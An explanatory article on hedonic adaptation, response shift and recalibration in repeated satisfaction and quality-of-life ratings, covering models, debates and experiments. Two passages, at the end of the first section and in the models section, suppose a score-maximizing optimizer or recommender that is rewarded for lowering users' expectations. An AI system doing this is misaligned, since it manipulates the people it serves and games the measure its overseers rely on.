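# Hedonic adaptation, response shift and scale recalibration in repeated satisfaction reports

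## What a satisfaction score records, and how its meaning can change

People's circumstances can change a good deal while their answers to questions about how satisfied they are change much less. Hedonic adaptation and response shift are two explanations for this. Hedonic adaptation is the fading of a real feeling, good or bad, as a person gets used to a changed circumstance. Response shift is a change over time in what a person's self-rating means, so that change in the thing measured does not fully explain the change in the score. One form of response shift is recalibration, a change in the person's internal standard for the points of the scale. Recalibration is also called rescaling, scale norming and renorming, because psychologists, health researchers and economists came to these ideas by different routes. The ideas matter most when someone asks the same people, or the same population,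 the same question year after year and interprets the difference between the answers as progress or decline.

### The number and the state behind it

Suppose a landlord asks a tenant every January how satisfied they are with their flat, on a scale from 0 to 10. The tenant answers 7. Over the year the landlord replaces the draughty windows, making the flat warmer and quieter. The next January, the tenant answers 7 again.

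The tenant's score of 7 is their reported satisfaction. Their latent satisfaction is how satisfied they really are with the flat, which the landlord wants to know but nobody observes directly. The reporting function is the rule by which the tenant turns latent satisfaction into a number.

Little keeps that rule fixed. In *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, the economists Prati and Senik (2026) point out that satisfaction scales have no unit like the metre or kilogram. The Cantril ladder, a widely used survey question, asks people where they stand on a ladder whose top is "the best possible life for you" and whose bottom is the worst. Respondents have to decide for themselves what both ends mean, and they seem to do it by looking at the range of what is possible around them. Prati and Senik cite a 1988 experiment in which Bernard van Praag and colleagues asked people to attach ages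 to five labels running from "young" to "old". Participants divided the life expectancy of the time into five equal spans of 15 years. If life expectancy rose to 100, people using the same method would presumably describe the same 35-year-old as "somewhat young" rather than "middle-aged".

A little notation helps here. Write S₁ and S₂ for the tenant's latent satisfaction in the two Januaries, and f₁ and f₂ for the reporting function in each. The landlord sees f₁(S₁) and f₂(S₂), and the difference between them splits into two parts:

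f₂(S₂) − f₁(S₁) = [f₂(S₂) − f₂(S₁)] + [f₂(S₁) − f₁(S₁)]

The first bracket is the change in the tenant's state, read on this year's scale. The second is the change in the answer that last year's state would get merely because the rule is different. Suppose the tenant, now used to good windows, would give last year's draughty flat a 5. Then the first bracket is +2, the second is −2, and the landlord sees no change. The awkward term is f₂(S₁), last year's state on this year's scale, because an ordinary yearly survey never collects it. (One can ask for it outright, by having people rate the past again with today's standards. Researchers call this a then-test.)

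The tenant could also have given the same two 7s if they were delighted with the windows for a month and then stopped noticing them. In that case S₂ equals S₁ and the rule hasn't changed, so the flat score is correct.

### Hedonic adaptation

The second story is the older one in psychology. Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell set it out in a 1971 chapter, *Hedonic Relativism and Planning the Good Society*, and it became known as the hedonic treadmill. They compared emotion to the senses. *Reflections on changeability versus stability of health-related quality of life* (Sprangers and Schwartz, 2008) gives the example of a perfume, or an awful aftershave, that is striking at first but that the wearer's companions soon stop smelling. Brickman and Campbell were drawing on the adaptation-level theory of the psychologist Harry Helson, who originally meant the concept to explain colour vision (Edwards,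 2018, *Harry Helson's Adaptation-Level Theory, Happiness Treadmills, and Behavioral Economics*).

Applied to happiness, the theory implies that people's feelings depend on the gap between what they have now and what they have known before. A month's salary pleases them if it is higher than earlier ones. People also compare themselves with others, so the same rise can still feel bad if co-workers earn more, as Luhmann and Intelisano (2018) explain in *Hedonic Adaptation and the Set Point for Subjective Well-Being*. Brickman and Campbell concluded that pleasure as a goal is "an ever-receding illusion", because people react briefly to good and bad events and then return to neutral.

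Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman looked for evidence of hedonic adaptation in *Lottery Winners and Accident Victims* (1978), which became one of the most cited studies in the field. They interviewed 22 winners of large lottery prizes, 22 controls and 29 people paralysed in accidents. Each person rated their present happiness from 0 to 5. The winners averaged 4.00, the controls 3.82 and the accident victims 2.96. The interviewers also asked how pleasant people found ordinary activities such as talking with a friend or eating breakfast. The winners rated these lower than the controls did, at 3.33 against 3.82.

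In the study, the accident victims rated themselves significantly less happy than the controls, although people often misreport it as finding that lottery winners and paraplegics end up equally happy. Diener, Lucas and Scollon (2006) reexamined the data in *Beyond the Hedonic Treadmill* and put the gap at about 0.75 standard deviations, which most psychologists would consider large. Readers were surprised that the victims' average was above the middle of the scale at all. Diener and colleagues reply that this surprise is evidence of how badly outsiders guess other people's feelings, not evidence that anyone has adapted.

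The lottery half is also weaker than its fame suggests. With 22 people in each group, a difference between winners and controls had a good chance of reaching significance only if it was around 0.85 standard deviations or larger, so the study could easily have missed a moderate, lasting gain from the money. The researchers also interviewed people only once and had no ratings from before the win or the accident, so they could compare the groups but could not show that anyone had returned to a baseline.

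Studies that follow the same people for years show adaptation, but less than the treadmill theory predicts. Diener and colleagues report that in German panel data, people who married became more satisfied for a short time and then drifted back. Widows and widowers took about eight years to recover almost completely. People certified as fully disabled reported life satisfaction 1.20 standard deviations below their earlier level, with very little recovery. The resulting revision of the theory drops the idea of a neutral resting point, since most people rate themselves above neutral most of the time. It also allows that the resting point differs between people and can change, and that a person's pleasant feelings and life satisfaction can move in opposite directions.

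However, all of this evidence consists of reports. A widow whose answers climb back over eight years may feel nearly as well as before, but she may also mean something different by a 7. The comparison with smell makes the second possibility easy to overlook, because ceasing to notice a perfume doesn't involve a rating scale. *The Many Faces of Hedonic Adaptation*, a paper in philosophical psychology, argues that social scientists have relied too heavily on the sensory comparison, and that judgement, background assumptions and ways of coping also contribute to adaptation. If that is right, the processes that change how people feel are closely related to those that change how they answer.

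### Response shift

Researchers who evaluated training courses encountered the problem of changed answers before health researchers did. In 1976 Robert Golembiewski and two colleagues, who studied attempts to change how organizations work, divided changes in questionnaire answers into three types. *The Measurement and Control of Beta Change* (Bedeian, Armenakis and Gibson, 1980) gives the clearest account. Alpha change is a real change in behaviour, rated on the same scale and with the same understanding of the question. Beta change is a change in the scale, as when someone rates a behaviour 2 and later rates the identical behaviour 3. Gamma change is a change in the concept. After a leadership course, employees may mean something different by "peer leadership", which makes comparing their answers from before and after nearly pointless unless the course was meant to change the concept.

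The term "response shift" comes from a puzzle that George Howard and colleagues encountered in 1979 while evaluating an Air Force communication skills course meant to make participants less dogmatic. According to Nimon and Allen (2007), in *A Review of the Retrospective Pretest*, participants rated themselves as more dogmatic after the workshop than before it, suggesting that the course had made them worse. When Howard's team interviewed them, participants explained that the workshop had changed their view of how dogmatic they had been beforehand. They had arrived thinking they were fairly open-minded, then learned what dogmatism looks like.

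So the team ran the study again with two groups. One group rated itself before and after the workshop and showed no change. The other gave both ratings at the end, one for now and one for how they had been before the workshop, and 71% of that group reported becoming less dogmatic. The two groups' ratings of their present selves did not differ significantly, so the difference came from how they rated their earlier selves. This fits a changed standard well, and the second group's written comments on the course agreed with its ratings. But it is not proof, because people who have just taken a course expect to have improved and may rate their former selves lower to match.

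Mirjam Sprangers and Carolyn Schwartz brought the two lines of research together in 1999 to study patients' quality of life. Doctors had noticed that people with life-threatening illnesses sometimes report a stable or even improving quality of life. One possible explanation was that the question had changed meaning for these patients. Sprangers and Schwartz's working definition of response shift has three parts, and *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* (Vanier, Oort and colleagues, 2021) illustrates each with a case.

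Recalibration is what Golembiewski called beta change. A patient with chronic back pain rates it 5 out of 10, where 10 is the worst pain imaginable. The patient then has renal colic, the extreme pain that a kidney stone can cause, and afterwards rates the back pain 3. The back hurts exactly as much as before, but the worst pain the patient can imagine is now more severe. If the steps of the scale are equal, it is about two thirds more severe, because the same back pain was half of the old maximum and is three tenths of the new one.

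Reprioritization is a change in how much each part of life counts towards the overall rating. After a car crash that causes lasting mobility problems, friends and family may come to matter more to someone's quality of life than physical ability does. Suppose physical functioning and social life were both rated 8 before the crash and counted equally, for an overall rating of 8. The crash lowers physical functioning to 3. With the old weights, the overall rating would fall to 5.5, but if social life now carries four fifths of the weight, it falls only to 7.

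In reconceptualization, which corresponds to gamma change, a person comes to include something new in what they are rating. For example, someone who thought of exhaustion as physical may, after a depression, count it as part of mental health, so they are answering a broader question even though the questionnaire's wording is the same.

Vanier and colleagues later tightened the definition, so that response shift occurs whenever the observed change in a score is not fully explained by change in what the questionnaire is meant to measure. Once we know how much a patient's quality of life changed, if any other fact about the patient, such as a health crisis or a way of coping with it, helps to predict how much the score changed, there is response shift. Recalibration, reprioritization and reconceptualization are then ways response shift can come about rather than its definition. Researchers still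 disagree about what should count as response shift, especially for reprioritization, which can look like a real change in how good someone's life is.

Hedonic adaptation falls outside this definition. If the tenant's pleasure in the windows has faded and the score is back where it was, the score still reflects the feeling accurately. But the same process can change both a person's state and the standard they use to judge it. A patient who copes with an illness by seeking support may become less tired and may also come to judge tiredness by a different standard. Vanier and colleagues model these as two separate paths, and only the second is response shift.

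### Steering by repeated ratings

The two explanations of a flat score call for opposite decisions. If the tenant's pleasure in the windows has faded, the landlord might do better to spend the money on something people do not get used to. If the tenant's standards have risen, the windows were a success and taking them out would be a mistake, but the landlord cannot tell from the questionnaire which has happened. Governments face the same problem on a larger scale. Prati and Senik note that 85% of OECD countries with a national well-being framework use life satisfaction in it. In many rich countries, average life satisfaction has hardly moved over decades of economic growth. The opposite error is also possible. A pain clinic that treated the back patient between the two ratings would record a two-point improvement that the kidney stone had produced. A person in charge of a product or a policy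 can at least consider these possibilities, but an optimizer, meaning any system that adjusts what it does to raise a measured score, can use only the score. A recommender built that way is no longer rewarded for a lasting improvement once its users' standards have caught up, but is still rewarded for anything else that raises the score.

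## Models and arguments: a change in feeling or a change in reporting

Prati and Senik write the two explanations of a flat score as equations that differ only in where people's aspirations come in. Let c stand for a person's circumstances, such as income, and a for the level they aspire to. Latent satisfaction is h, the reporting function is f, and LS is the life satisfaction the person reports. In the hedonic treadmill model,

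LS = f(h(c, a))

The feeling depends on circumstances and aspirations together, so if both rise at the same pace, people feel no better than before. In the rescaling model,

LS = f(h(c), a)

In the reporting model, people's feelings depend only on their circumstances, and their aspirations affect only the number they report. As life improves, people become more satisfied but also rate their lives by a stricter standard.

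The position of the bracket matters when aspirations fall while circumstances stay the same. Reported satisfaction rises in both models, but people feel better only in the treadmill model. In the rescaling model, they give the same feeling a higher rating. An optimizer rewarded for reported satisfaction would get the same reward for lowering its users' expectations in either model.

### Why the scores fit both models

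Neither equation specifies how aspirations move. Frederick and Loewenstein (1999), in *Hedonic Adaptation*, give a widely used rule for this. Each day, the level a person is used to moves part of the way towards whatever they experienced the day before:

a(today) = α × c(yesterday) + (1 − α) × a(yesterday)

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets the speed of adaptation, and the person's feeling is the gap c − a. Frederick and Loewenstein work through a week with α at 0.5. We can take c to be the number of encyclopedias someone sells each day, after a long run of selling three:

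| | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales (c) | 3 | 5 | 12 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Level the seller is used to (a) | 3 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 6 | 5.5 | 5.25 |
| Feeling (c − a) | 0 | +2 | +8 | −4 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.25 |

Five sales make Tuesday a good day, but after twelve sales on Wednesday, five make Friday a bad day. Five sales a day then feel gradually less bad through Sunday.

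Suppose a researcher asks the seller for a satisfaction rating every evening, and the seller answers 5 plus half of the day's feeling. The answer is 6 on Tuesday and 4.5 on Friday. A different seller might have no treadmill, so that five sales feel equally good on both days. But when choosing a number, this seller compares the day with what they are used to and answers 5 plus half of c − a, which again gives 6 and 4.5.

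The two formulas give the same result for every value of c and a, so neither a longer survey nor exact data on sales and aspirations would help the researcher choose between them. This is why evidence about aspirations so often fails to show which model is right. Prati and Senik mention Alois Stutzer's finding, in Swiss data, that higher income aspirations go with lower life satisfaction, which both models predict. Prati and Senik conclude that nobody has yet definitively distinguished the two models, and they see little reason to treat them as mutually exclusive.

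### Shifting and stretching the scale

To make rescaling precise, Prati and Senik assume that people give 0 to the worst life they consider possible and 10 to the best, and space the other numbers evenly in between. Call the latent satisfaction at the two ends h_min and h_max. Someone at h has covered (h − h_min)/(h_max − h_min) of the distance from bottom to top, and their answer is ten times that fraction. Write k for h_min, and d for (h_max − h_min)/10, which is the amount of satisfaction in one step of the scale. Then

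LS = (h − k)/d

Latent satisfaction has no unit of its own, so Prati and Senik measure it in points on the first survey's scale. They set k to 0 and d to 1 for that year, which makes LS equal to h. They then express later years in the same points, much as economists express prices in the money of a base year.

A change in k shifts the scale and moves everyone's answer by the same amount. If k rises to 2 while d stays at 1, the scale covers 2 to 12 instead of 0 to 10, and a person whose latent satisfaction is 8 answers 6. An increase in d stretches the scale and lowers high answers more than low ones. If the best possible life gets a tenth better and the worst stays at 0, d is 1.1, and the person at 8 answers 8/1.1, or about 7.3. That is about 0.7 lower than before, while someone at 2 answers only about 0.2 lower.

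This can hide a real gain completely. Suppose a person's latent satisfaction rises from 6 to 7.2 while d rises from 1 to 1.2. The person is a fifth more satisfied but answers 6 both times (6/1 and 7.2/1.2).

The same pair of 6s also fits many other histories. Perhaps nothing changed. Perhaps h rose to 7 and the scale shifted up by 1, or h fell to 5 while people's idea of the best possible life shrank, making d five sixths. For any k and d, a latent satisfaction of d × LS + k would have produced the same answer. The identification problem is that each survey gives one equation with three unknowns (h, d and k).

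A rating of the past on today's scale supplies another equation. Call it R. If the person remembers their earlier state correctly, R = (h₁ − k₂)/d₂, and subtracting it from today's answer gives

LS₂ − R = (h₂ − h₁)/d₂

The shift k has dropped out, but the stretch d remains. In the example, the person would now rate the earlier year 6/1.2, or 5. A researcher who has the two original ratings of 6 and the retrospective rating of 5 can infer a gain, but its size depends on how the scale is assumed to have changed. If the scale only stretched, the gain is 1.2 first-year points, and if it only shifted, the gain is 1. Prati and Senik's estimates for the United States also depend on one of these two assumptions.

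Even the existence of the gain depends on accepting the rescaling model. Richard Easterlin, the economist who first pointed to the flat trend in national happiness, explained people's low ratings of their past differently. He thought people recall what they had, rather than how they felt, and judge it by what they want now. If an encyclopedia seller on a treadmill reasons this way when asked on Friday about Tuesday, he will compare Tuesday's five sales with Friday's level of 6 and answer 4.5. A rescaling seller, who remembers Tuesday's feeling perfectly and marks it on Friday's scale, will also answer 4.5. Only the first seller is mistaken about Tuesday, but their answers are identical.

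### Standards that change the feeling as well

In the accounts so far, aspirations affect either the feeling or the report, but they can also affect both. Fabian (2021), in *Scale Norming Undermines the Use of Life Satisfaction Scale Data*, compares the reporting function to marking. Two teachers can rank the same pupils' work identically but give different grades because one is stricter. Scale norming is a change in how strictly a person marks their own satisfaction, so someone whose latent satisfaction stays at 7 may report 4 one year and 6 the next.

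Fabian suggests that people may change what their scores mean because they are nearing the top of the scale. Someone whose life is improving might report 7, then 8, and see that they will soon reach 10. They may not want to say that they have the best life possible for them, so they keep answering 8, even though an 8 now stands for a better life than it did before. If many people do this, it could explain why average life satisfaction in rich countries seems so hard to raise above 8.

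In adaptation, only the feeling changes. For example, a person's satisfaction rating might fall from 7 to 3 after they burn their forearm, then return to 7 as they stop being embarrassed by the scar.

A shift in reference point combines a change in feeling with a change in reporting. For example, someone who misses the gym during a lockdown might make a point of being grateful that they are not ill. They now judge their life by a lower standard, and they feel better because of it. In Prati and Senik's notation, a appears twice: LS = f(h(c, a), a). Fabian requires the new standard to cause the new feeling, so it doesn't count if a person happens to start rating their life more generously in the same year that a hobby goes well. That is scale norming plus an unrelated improvement in how they feel.

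Fabian's "scale norming" is broader than recalibration. It also includes cases where a person thinks mainly about their business when surveyed at the end of the financial year, and about their family when surveyed again at Christmas.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman spent several years trying to show that something like the rescaling model was true. In *The sad tale of the aspiration treadmill*, Kahneman (2008) recounts that the idea came from an argument with his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman, who was sure that people were happier in California. Surveys showed that Californians were not especially satisfied with their lives. The couple thought that Californians might feel better but give their lives only ordinary ratings because they had come to expect so much. On this "aspiration treadmill", unlike the hedonic treadmill, people's feelings improve, but their expectations rise to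 match.

If high standards hold down ratings of life as a whole, then income, marriage and education should make a bigger difference to how people feel from hour to hour than to their life satisfaction. Kahneman's team tested this by asking large samples of women to reconstruct a day, episode by episode, and averaging the feelings they described. They found the opposite. Teachers in top-rated and inferior schools, for instance, differed more in how satisfied they were with their work than in how they felt while doing it. Kahneman gave up the idea, though he still found it attractive.

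That was a fair test of whether aspirations explain the small differences between people in one country at one time, but it is weaker evidence about change over decades. The women also had to rate their feelings, so the better measure had a reporting function of its own. The result may also mean that feeling good and judging one's life to be good are different things, in which case researchers can't use either to check the other.

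Kahneman also cites a Gallup survey of more than 130,000 people in 126 countries, which found a correlation above 0.40 between a person's life satisfaction and their country's GDP. If people everywhere had adapted fully to local conditions, the gap in life satisfaction between rich and poor countries should have mostly disappeared. Prati and Senik read Kahneman's conclusion as favouring rescaling. Rescaling fits the survey result if people all over the world share one idea of the best possible life, which rises over time. But a hedonic treadmill would produce the same pattern if people everywhere compared themselves with the richest countries.

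### The dispute over "response shift"

Health researchers had a similar argument in 2010, when Peter Ubel, Yvette Peeters and Dylan Smith proposed abandoning the term "response shift". Their paper, which Peeters reprinted in *Mind the Gap* (2011), uses two invented cases. In the first, a man paralysed in an accident rates his quality of life at 36 out of 100 several months later. By eighteen months he has taken up wheelchair basketball and returned to church, video recordings show him smiling more and frowning less, and his rating is 67. In the second, which resembles the case of the back-pain patient, a woman lowers her rating of chronic leg pain from 7 to 5 after a kidney stone, although she grimaces as often as before. Both are response shifts under Sprangers and Schwartz's 1999 definition, but only the woman's score is misleading. Ubel, Peeters and Smith proposed calling her case recalibration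 and his adaptation.

Ubel, Peeters and Smith also disliked what the term "response shift" implied about disabled people. In a study of multiple sclerosis, Schwartz and colleagues had put the word "gain" in quotation marks when they described patients whose quality of life held steady for five years. Ubel and his colleagues thought the quotation marks implied that people who find happiness by changing their goals have not really found it.

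Sprangers and Schwartz agreed that the term caused confusion, and they did not doubt that the man's life had improved. But they denied that 67 minus 36 measures the improvement. In the later rating he gave weight to what he could still do, and to a spiritual life that had been irrelevant just before the accident, so the two numbers rate different things. They also did not think that cases could be sorted neatly into error and real change. A patient who is frightened at the start of radiotherapy, for example, may meet others who are far worse off, feel better, and at the same time begin to judge his mood by a different standard. They added that response shift is a problem only when someone compares scores, so a single high rating is no reason for suspicion.

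Reeve (2010), in *An opportunity to refine our understanding of "response shift"*, saw no advantage in dropping a term that the field already knew. Ubel and Smith (2010), in *Why should changing the bathwater have to harm the baby?*, agreed with their critics on a great deal, and the term "response shift" remained in use.

It seems to me that most of the disagreement was over what "true change" is supposed to be a change in.

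Frans Oort and colleagues had already distinguished two perspectives on response shift in 2009, as Vanier and colleagues explain. From the measurement perspective, response shift occurs when the score does not fully reflect change in the thing measured. From the conceptual perspective, it occurs when something beyond the usual explanations, such as a way of coping, has changed the thing itself. The paralysed man could easily show response shift from the conceptual perspective but not from the measurement perspective.

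Vanier and colleagues keep only the measurement perspective. In their notation, there is response shift if

ψ₁(observed change | target change) ≠ ψ₂(observed change | target change, other variables)

where ψ₁ and ψ₂ are probability distributions, the bar means "given", and the target is whatever the questionnaire is meant to measure.

The inequality alone would also hold for patients who exaggerate their progress to please a doctor or justify their effort. Sprangers, Sawatzky and colleagues (2023), in *Implications of the syntheses on definition, theory, and methods*, therefore add that the discrepancy must come from a change in what the evaluation means to the person. They also separate response shift from adaptation. A mindfulness course may help someone cope with fatigue without changing how they use a fatigue scale, and a car accident may change someone's answers before they have had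 time to adapt. However, none of the existing quantitative methods can show unequivocally that a change in meaning caused a discrepancy.

Bruce Rapkin and Carolyn Schwartz start from the process of answering. Rapkin and Schwartz, in *Toward a theoretical model of quality-of-life appraisal* (2004), divide it into four steps. A person decides which parts of life the question is about, recalls some experiences from those parts, compares each experience with a standard, and combines the results. If x is an experience, o the standard for it and w its weight, the person's quality of life is

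q = w₁(x₁ − o₁) + w₂(x₂ − o₂) + …

A change in the parts of life a patient considers corresponds to reconceptualization, a change in the weights or the choice of experiences corresponds to reprioritization, and a change in standards corresponds to recalibration. Rapkin and Schwartz then predict how much the patient's rating should change, given their health, treatment and life events. The actual change may differ from this prediction, and response shift is the part of the difference explained by changes in appraisal.

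In this equation, *q* is the true score before any reporting error, and it already includes the standards. In Prati and Senik's terms, Rapkin and Schwartz have put *a* inside *h*, as in the treadmill model. Ubel, Peeters and Smith treat recalibration as a fault in the report, so the two groups can use "recalibration" for changes in different parts of the equation.

### Friendship over sport

If the woman with the leg pain gives a different score only because her standard has changed, all sides accept that her two scores are not comparable. Ratings from people of different ages may not be comparable either. Ubel and colleagues found that older people redefine "perfect health", so a rating of 90 out of 100 may mean something different at 35 than at 85. Lacey, Fagerlin and colleagues, in *Are They Really That Happy?*, looked for this kind of recalibration in ratings of well-being.

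But a new standard often changes how a person feels as well as the rating she gives. Rapkin and Schwartz describe a patient who is frustrated by slow rehabilitation and rates her functioning far below what a performance test shows. Later she adjusts her expectations, begins to take satisfaction in small gains, and gives higher ratings. They call this recalibration and deny that it is merely a statistical artefact. On Fabian's definitions, it is a shift in reference point, and her mood has really improved.

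Reprioritization is harder to classify as a change in feeling or a change in reporting. The car-crash patient's overall rating fell from 8 to 7, rather than to 5.5, because friendship had come to count for more than physical ability. The patient could be misreporting by 1.5 points, or could be 1.5 points better off than they would otherwise have been.

Ubel, Peeters and Smith would say the patient is better off. They cite a study of men with side effects from prostate cancer treatment, in which those who changed what mattered to them kept a high quality of life, while quality of life declined in those who did not. Frederick and Loewenstein likewise count taking up Scrabble instead of tennis after paraplegia as hedonic adaptation. On Vanier and colleagues' definition, the answer depends on the target, which is what the questionnaire is meant to measure. If the target is how good the patient's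 life is in the patient's own judgment, it fell by 1 point, as did the score, and there was no response shift. If the target is quality of life with both domains counting equally, it fell by 2.5 points, and the 1.5-point difference from the score is response shift.

The patient is telling the truth on either reading, and by their own standards is better off than someone with the same injuries who still longs to play sport. But the score can still mislead a hospital. If a treatment raises physical functioning from 3 to 8, the overall rating rises by 2.5 points with the old weights but by only 1 point with the new ones. The treatment looks less than half as good because the patient coped well before receiving it.

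This assumes that friendship has come to matter more in the patient's life, and not just while they answer the question. Fabian points out that people tend to answer based on whatever is bothering them at the time. Someone surveyed during a bad month at work may forget the good salary and pleasant colleagues that would dominate their answer in the other eleven months of the year. The change in their score is then an error, because it comes from weights they applied only while answering, not from a change in what matters in their life.

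Ubel, Peeters and Smith are themselves unsure about reconceptualization. A person may take quality of life to mean being in a good mood before an illness and doing worthwhile things afterwards. If researchers want people to apply their own idea of a good life, both answers are valid. If they want to know how much the person's mood has changed, they should ask about mood.

### Adaptive preferences

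Even an accurate report of a real feeling may be a poor guide to how well someone's life is going, because people can have adaptive preferences, which they unconsciously alter to fit the options they have. A person who has gone without something for long enough may stop wanting it, and their contentment is then weak evidence that they don't need it. People who raise this objection accept that latent satisfaction is high and accurately reported, but question whether it is what we should care about.

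Fabian retells a case that shows why the objection is hard to dismiss. Early in chemotherapy, a man said that his illness limited his hobbies "quite a bit", because gardening had become very difficult. Four weeks later he could not garden at all, but he had taken up reading and said he was limited "a little". He had chosen gardening when he could do both, which suggests that he had lost something and lowered his expectations. But he may also have discovered that he liked reading more than he thought he would.

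People who live with such losses describe their lives differently from how outsiders imagine them. In one of the studies in Peeters's thesis, patients with rheumatoid arthritis named what had been important to them in the previous week, and members of the public did the same while imagining they had the disease. The public concentrated on areas of life that arthritis damages, while the patients named both good and bad things, many of which had to do with life in general. If outsiders leave out most of what is important in a patient's week, distorted preferences are not needed to explain why the patient gives a high rating.

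Peeters also combined 30 studies that compared how patients and non-patients value states of health. Patients gave values that were 0.2 standard deviations higher overall. In the studies that used a time trade-off, which asks how many years of life a person would give up to spend the rest in perfect health, patients' values were higher by 0.05 on a scale where 0 is death and 1 is perfect health. Recalibration is unlikely to explain this difference, because the method has no numbered steps for people to reinterpret. But patients may just be reluctant to give up years of their own lives, and a method based on gambles showed no significant difference.

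Testimony can't fully answer the objection, because someone whose preferences had adapted would also sincerely report being content. But a critic who discounts every such report for this reason is assuming, without evidence about the person, that the preferences people had before the illness, or that healthy people have now, are the right ones. Healthy people's preferences also developed around the options they happened to have.

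A better test is whether contented people still want the thing they lack. Frederick and Loewenstein imagine a prisoner in a seven-foot cell. At first he is so miserable that a nine-foot cell would seem hardly any better. Once he has adapted, he is happier but also keener to get the larger cell. In a study that Rapkin and Schwartz describe, disabled people valued small gains in health more than healthy people did, which is some evidence of this pattern among patients. So a disabled person can truthfully report a good life and still want a better wheelchair, and the high rating is not a reason to refuse them one.

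## Experiments and interviews on how people choose a number

Hedonic adaptation and recalibration can both explain why patients rate life with their illness higher than healthy people who imagine having it do. Some researchers have tried to tell the two explanations apart with experiments in which they predict different answers. Others have asked people how they chose their number.

### Ranking instead of rating

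Fabian's strict and lenient teachers give different grades but rank the pupils in the same order. Lacey and colleagues based a test on this. If patients only rate more generously than other people, they should rate everything higher but rank their own disease where everyone else ranks it. If they really see their disease differently, they should rate and rank only that disease higher than other people do.

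The researchers used an internet survey panel to recruit 265 people with chronic lung disease, 366 with diabetes and 456 with neither. Each person rated the quality of life with each of 25 conditions, from 0 (no better than death) to 100 (ideal). Twenty-three were a mix that included dandruff, a long commute, a bad marriage and paralysis from the neck down. The other two were short descriptions of lung disease with breathlessness after one flight of stairs, and diabetes with daily injections but no complications. Participants then saw all 25 conditions ranked by their ratings and could make corrections.

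Patients with lung disease and patients with diabetes both rated and ranked their own disease higher than people with neither disease did, but they did not do this for each other's disease. For example, lung patients gave diabetes an average rating of 65.1, and people with neither disease gave it 63.6. The three groups had about the same average rating over the whole list and used the same part of the scale, with lowest ratings of 8 or 9 and highest ratings of about 93. The difference in ratings of lung disease was the weakest result and was significant only because the researchers used a one-tailed test. The difference in its ranking was clearer.

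This rules out the idea that the patients had shifted or stretched their whole scale, because a different k or d in Prati and Senik's formula, (h − k)/d, changes every answer but never the order of the answers.

This result doesn't rule out a lenient standard that applies to one item only. A lung patient might rate the commute and the bad marriage as anyone would, but read the lung question as asking about quality of life "for someone with bad lungs". Lung disease would then rise in both the ratings and the ranking, even if the patient thought no better of life with it than other people do. Patients may also picture a milder disease than outsiders do from the same two-line description. The study also compares groups at one time, and nobody ranked lung disease both before and after getting it, so the result can't show that any one person's view changed.

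The participants also rated their own lives. People with neither disease averaged 82.7, diabetes patients 78.5 and lung patients 73.0, so the patients reported a loss, but a smaller one than outsiders imagined. Lung patients who said the description resembled their own condition rated their lives at 72.3, whereas people with neither disease had rated the description at 54.4. No ranking supports this comparison, so a more lenient standard among the patients could explain part of the 18-point gap.

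The follow-up *Compared to what?* (Lacey, Loewenstein and Ubel, 2011) again compared ratings with rankings, this time for diabetes and obesity and with a larger sample of 1,865 participants. The researchers found evidence of recalibration for obesity but not for diabetes. So the method can detect recalibration when it is there, and the earlier finding about two diseases may not hold for others.

### Mood at random moments

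*Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis* (Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2005) measured feelings more directly than a disease rating does. It studied 49 people with kidney failure, who spent about three hours on a blood-filtering machine three times a week, and 49 healthy people of similar age, sex, race and education. Everyone carried a palmtop computer for a week. It beeped at random, usually once in every 90 minutes, and they rated their mood just before the beep from −2 (very unpleasant) to 2 (very pleasant), so they didn't have to remember a whole week or sum up their lives.

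The patients' mood averaged 0.70 and the healthy people's averaged 0.83. The difference was not significant, and the study was large enough to have a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.23, so any real gap was probably small. When the healthy people imagined being on dialysis, they predicted an average mood of −0.38, which is unpleasant on balance, although the patients reported that their lives were pleasant.

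The patients also estimated how they would feel if they had never had kidney disease, and their estimates averaged 1.16. Riis and colleagues treat this as an overestimate, because healthy people's actual average was 0.83. They infer that the patients had adapted without realizing how much.

But Riis and colleagues concede that they can't rule out renorming, in which a patient might call a mood "very pleasant" that a healthy person would call only "slightly pleasant". They doubt this happened, partly because of an early version of the ranking test. Yet renorming could also produce the 1.16. Suppose the patients were right that they would be happier without the disease, and would then feel just as the healthy group did. Then 1.16 and 0.83 describe the same mood on two scales. If the patients' scale differs only by a shift of 0.33, their 0.70 corresponds to 0.37 on the healthy group's scale,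 and they are noticeably less happy than the healthy group.

Even then, the healthy people's forecast of −0.38 would be too low by 0.75 points instead of 1.08. Renorming of this size could therefore explain some of the surprise, but not most of it. The patients had been on dialysis for an average of 3.3 years and nobody had recorded their moods before they fell ill, so the study can't show how far their moods had fallen or recovered.

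### Perfect health at 20 and at 85

A randomized experiment on the wording of a health question showed that changing the standard changes people's answers, even when everything else stays the same. In *What is perfect health to an 85-year-old?* (2005), Peter Ubel and colleagues asked 1,015 participants in a large American survey of people in their mid-fifties and older to rate their current health from 0 (death) to 100 (perfect health). One group got no further definition of perfect health. For a second group, 100 meant perfect health "for someone your age", and for a third, perfect health "for a 20-year-old".

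The average was 66 with the 20-year-old as the standard and 73 with the other two wordings. Because the questions were assigned at random, the groups should have been equally healthy, and the seven-point difference comes from the reporting function alone. The result also suggests that older people mostly compare themselves with people their own age when the question doesn't give a standard.

People don't fully adjust for their age when a question asks them to rate their health against "perfect health". Ratings varied with age under that wording, but not when the question added "for someone your age". Some people may adjust for their age while others don't, or everyone may adjust a little. If a person's standard also relaxes as they age, they could rate their health 73 at age 60 and 73 again at age 80, despite being in clearly worse health. The experiment makes this plausible but doesn't demonstrate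 it, because each person answered only once.

Ratings of other people's illnesses also depend on the question. According to *It must be awful for them*, ratings of quality of life with lung disease depend heavily on who gives them and on the details of the task.

### Forecasts after an injury

Healthy people underestimate how well they would adapt to an illness, but people who have just become disabled seem to overestimate how well they will adapt. *After Adversity Strikes* (Peeters, Smith and colleagues, 2011) followed 37 people who had lost a limb. Soon after leaving hospital, they had an average well-being score of 56.2 and expected it to reach 63.4 in three months, but it was 56.1. In a second study, patients with a new colostomy, an operation that diverts the bowel through an opening in the abdomen, expected to gain about ten points in a month but gained about four. When they looked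 back, they remembered gaining about nine.

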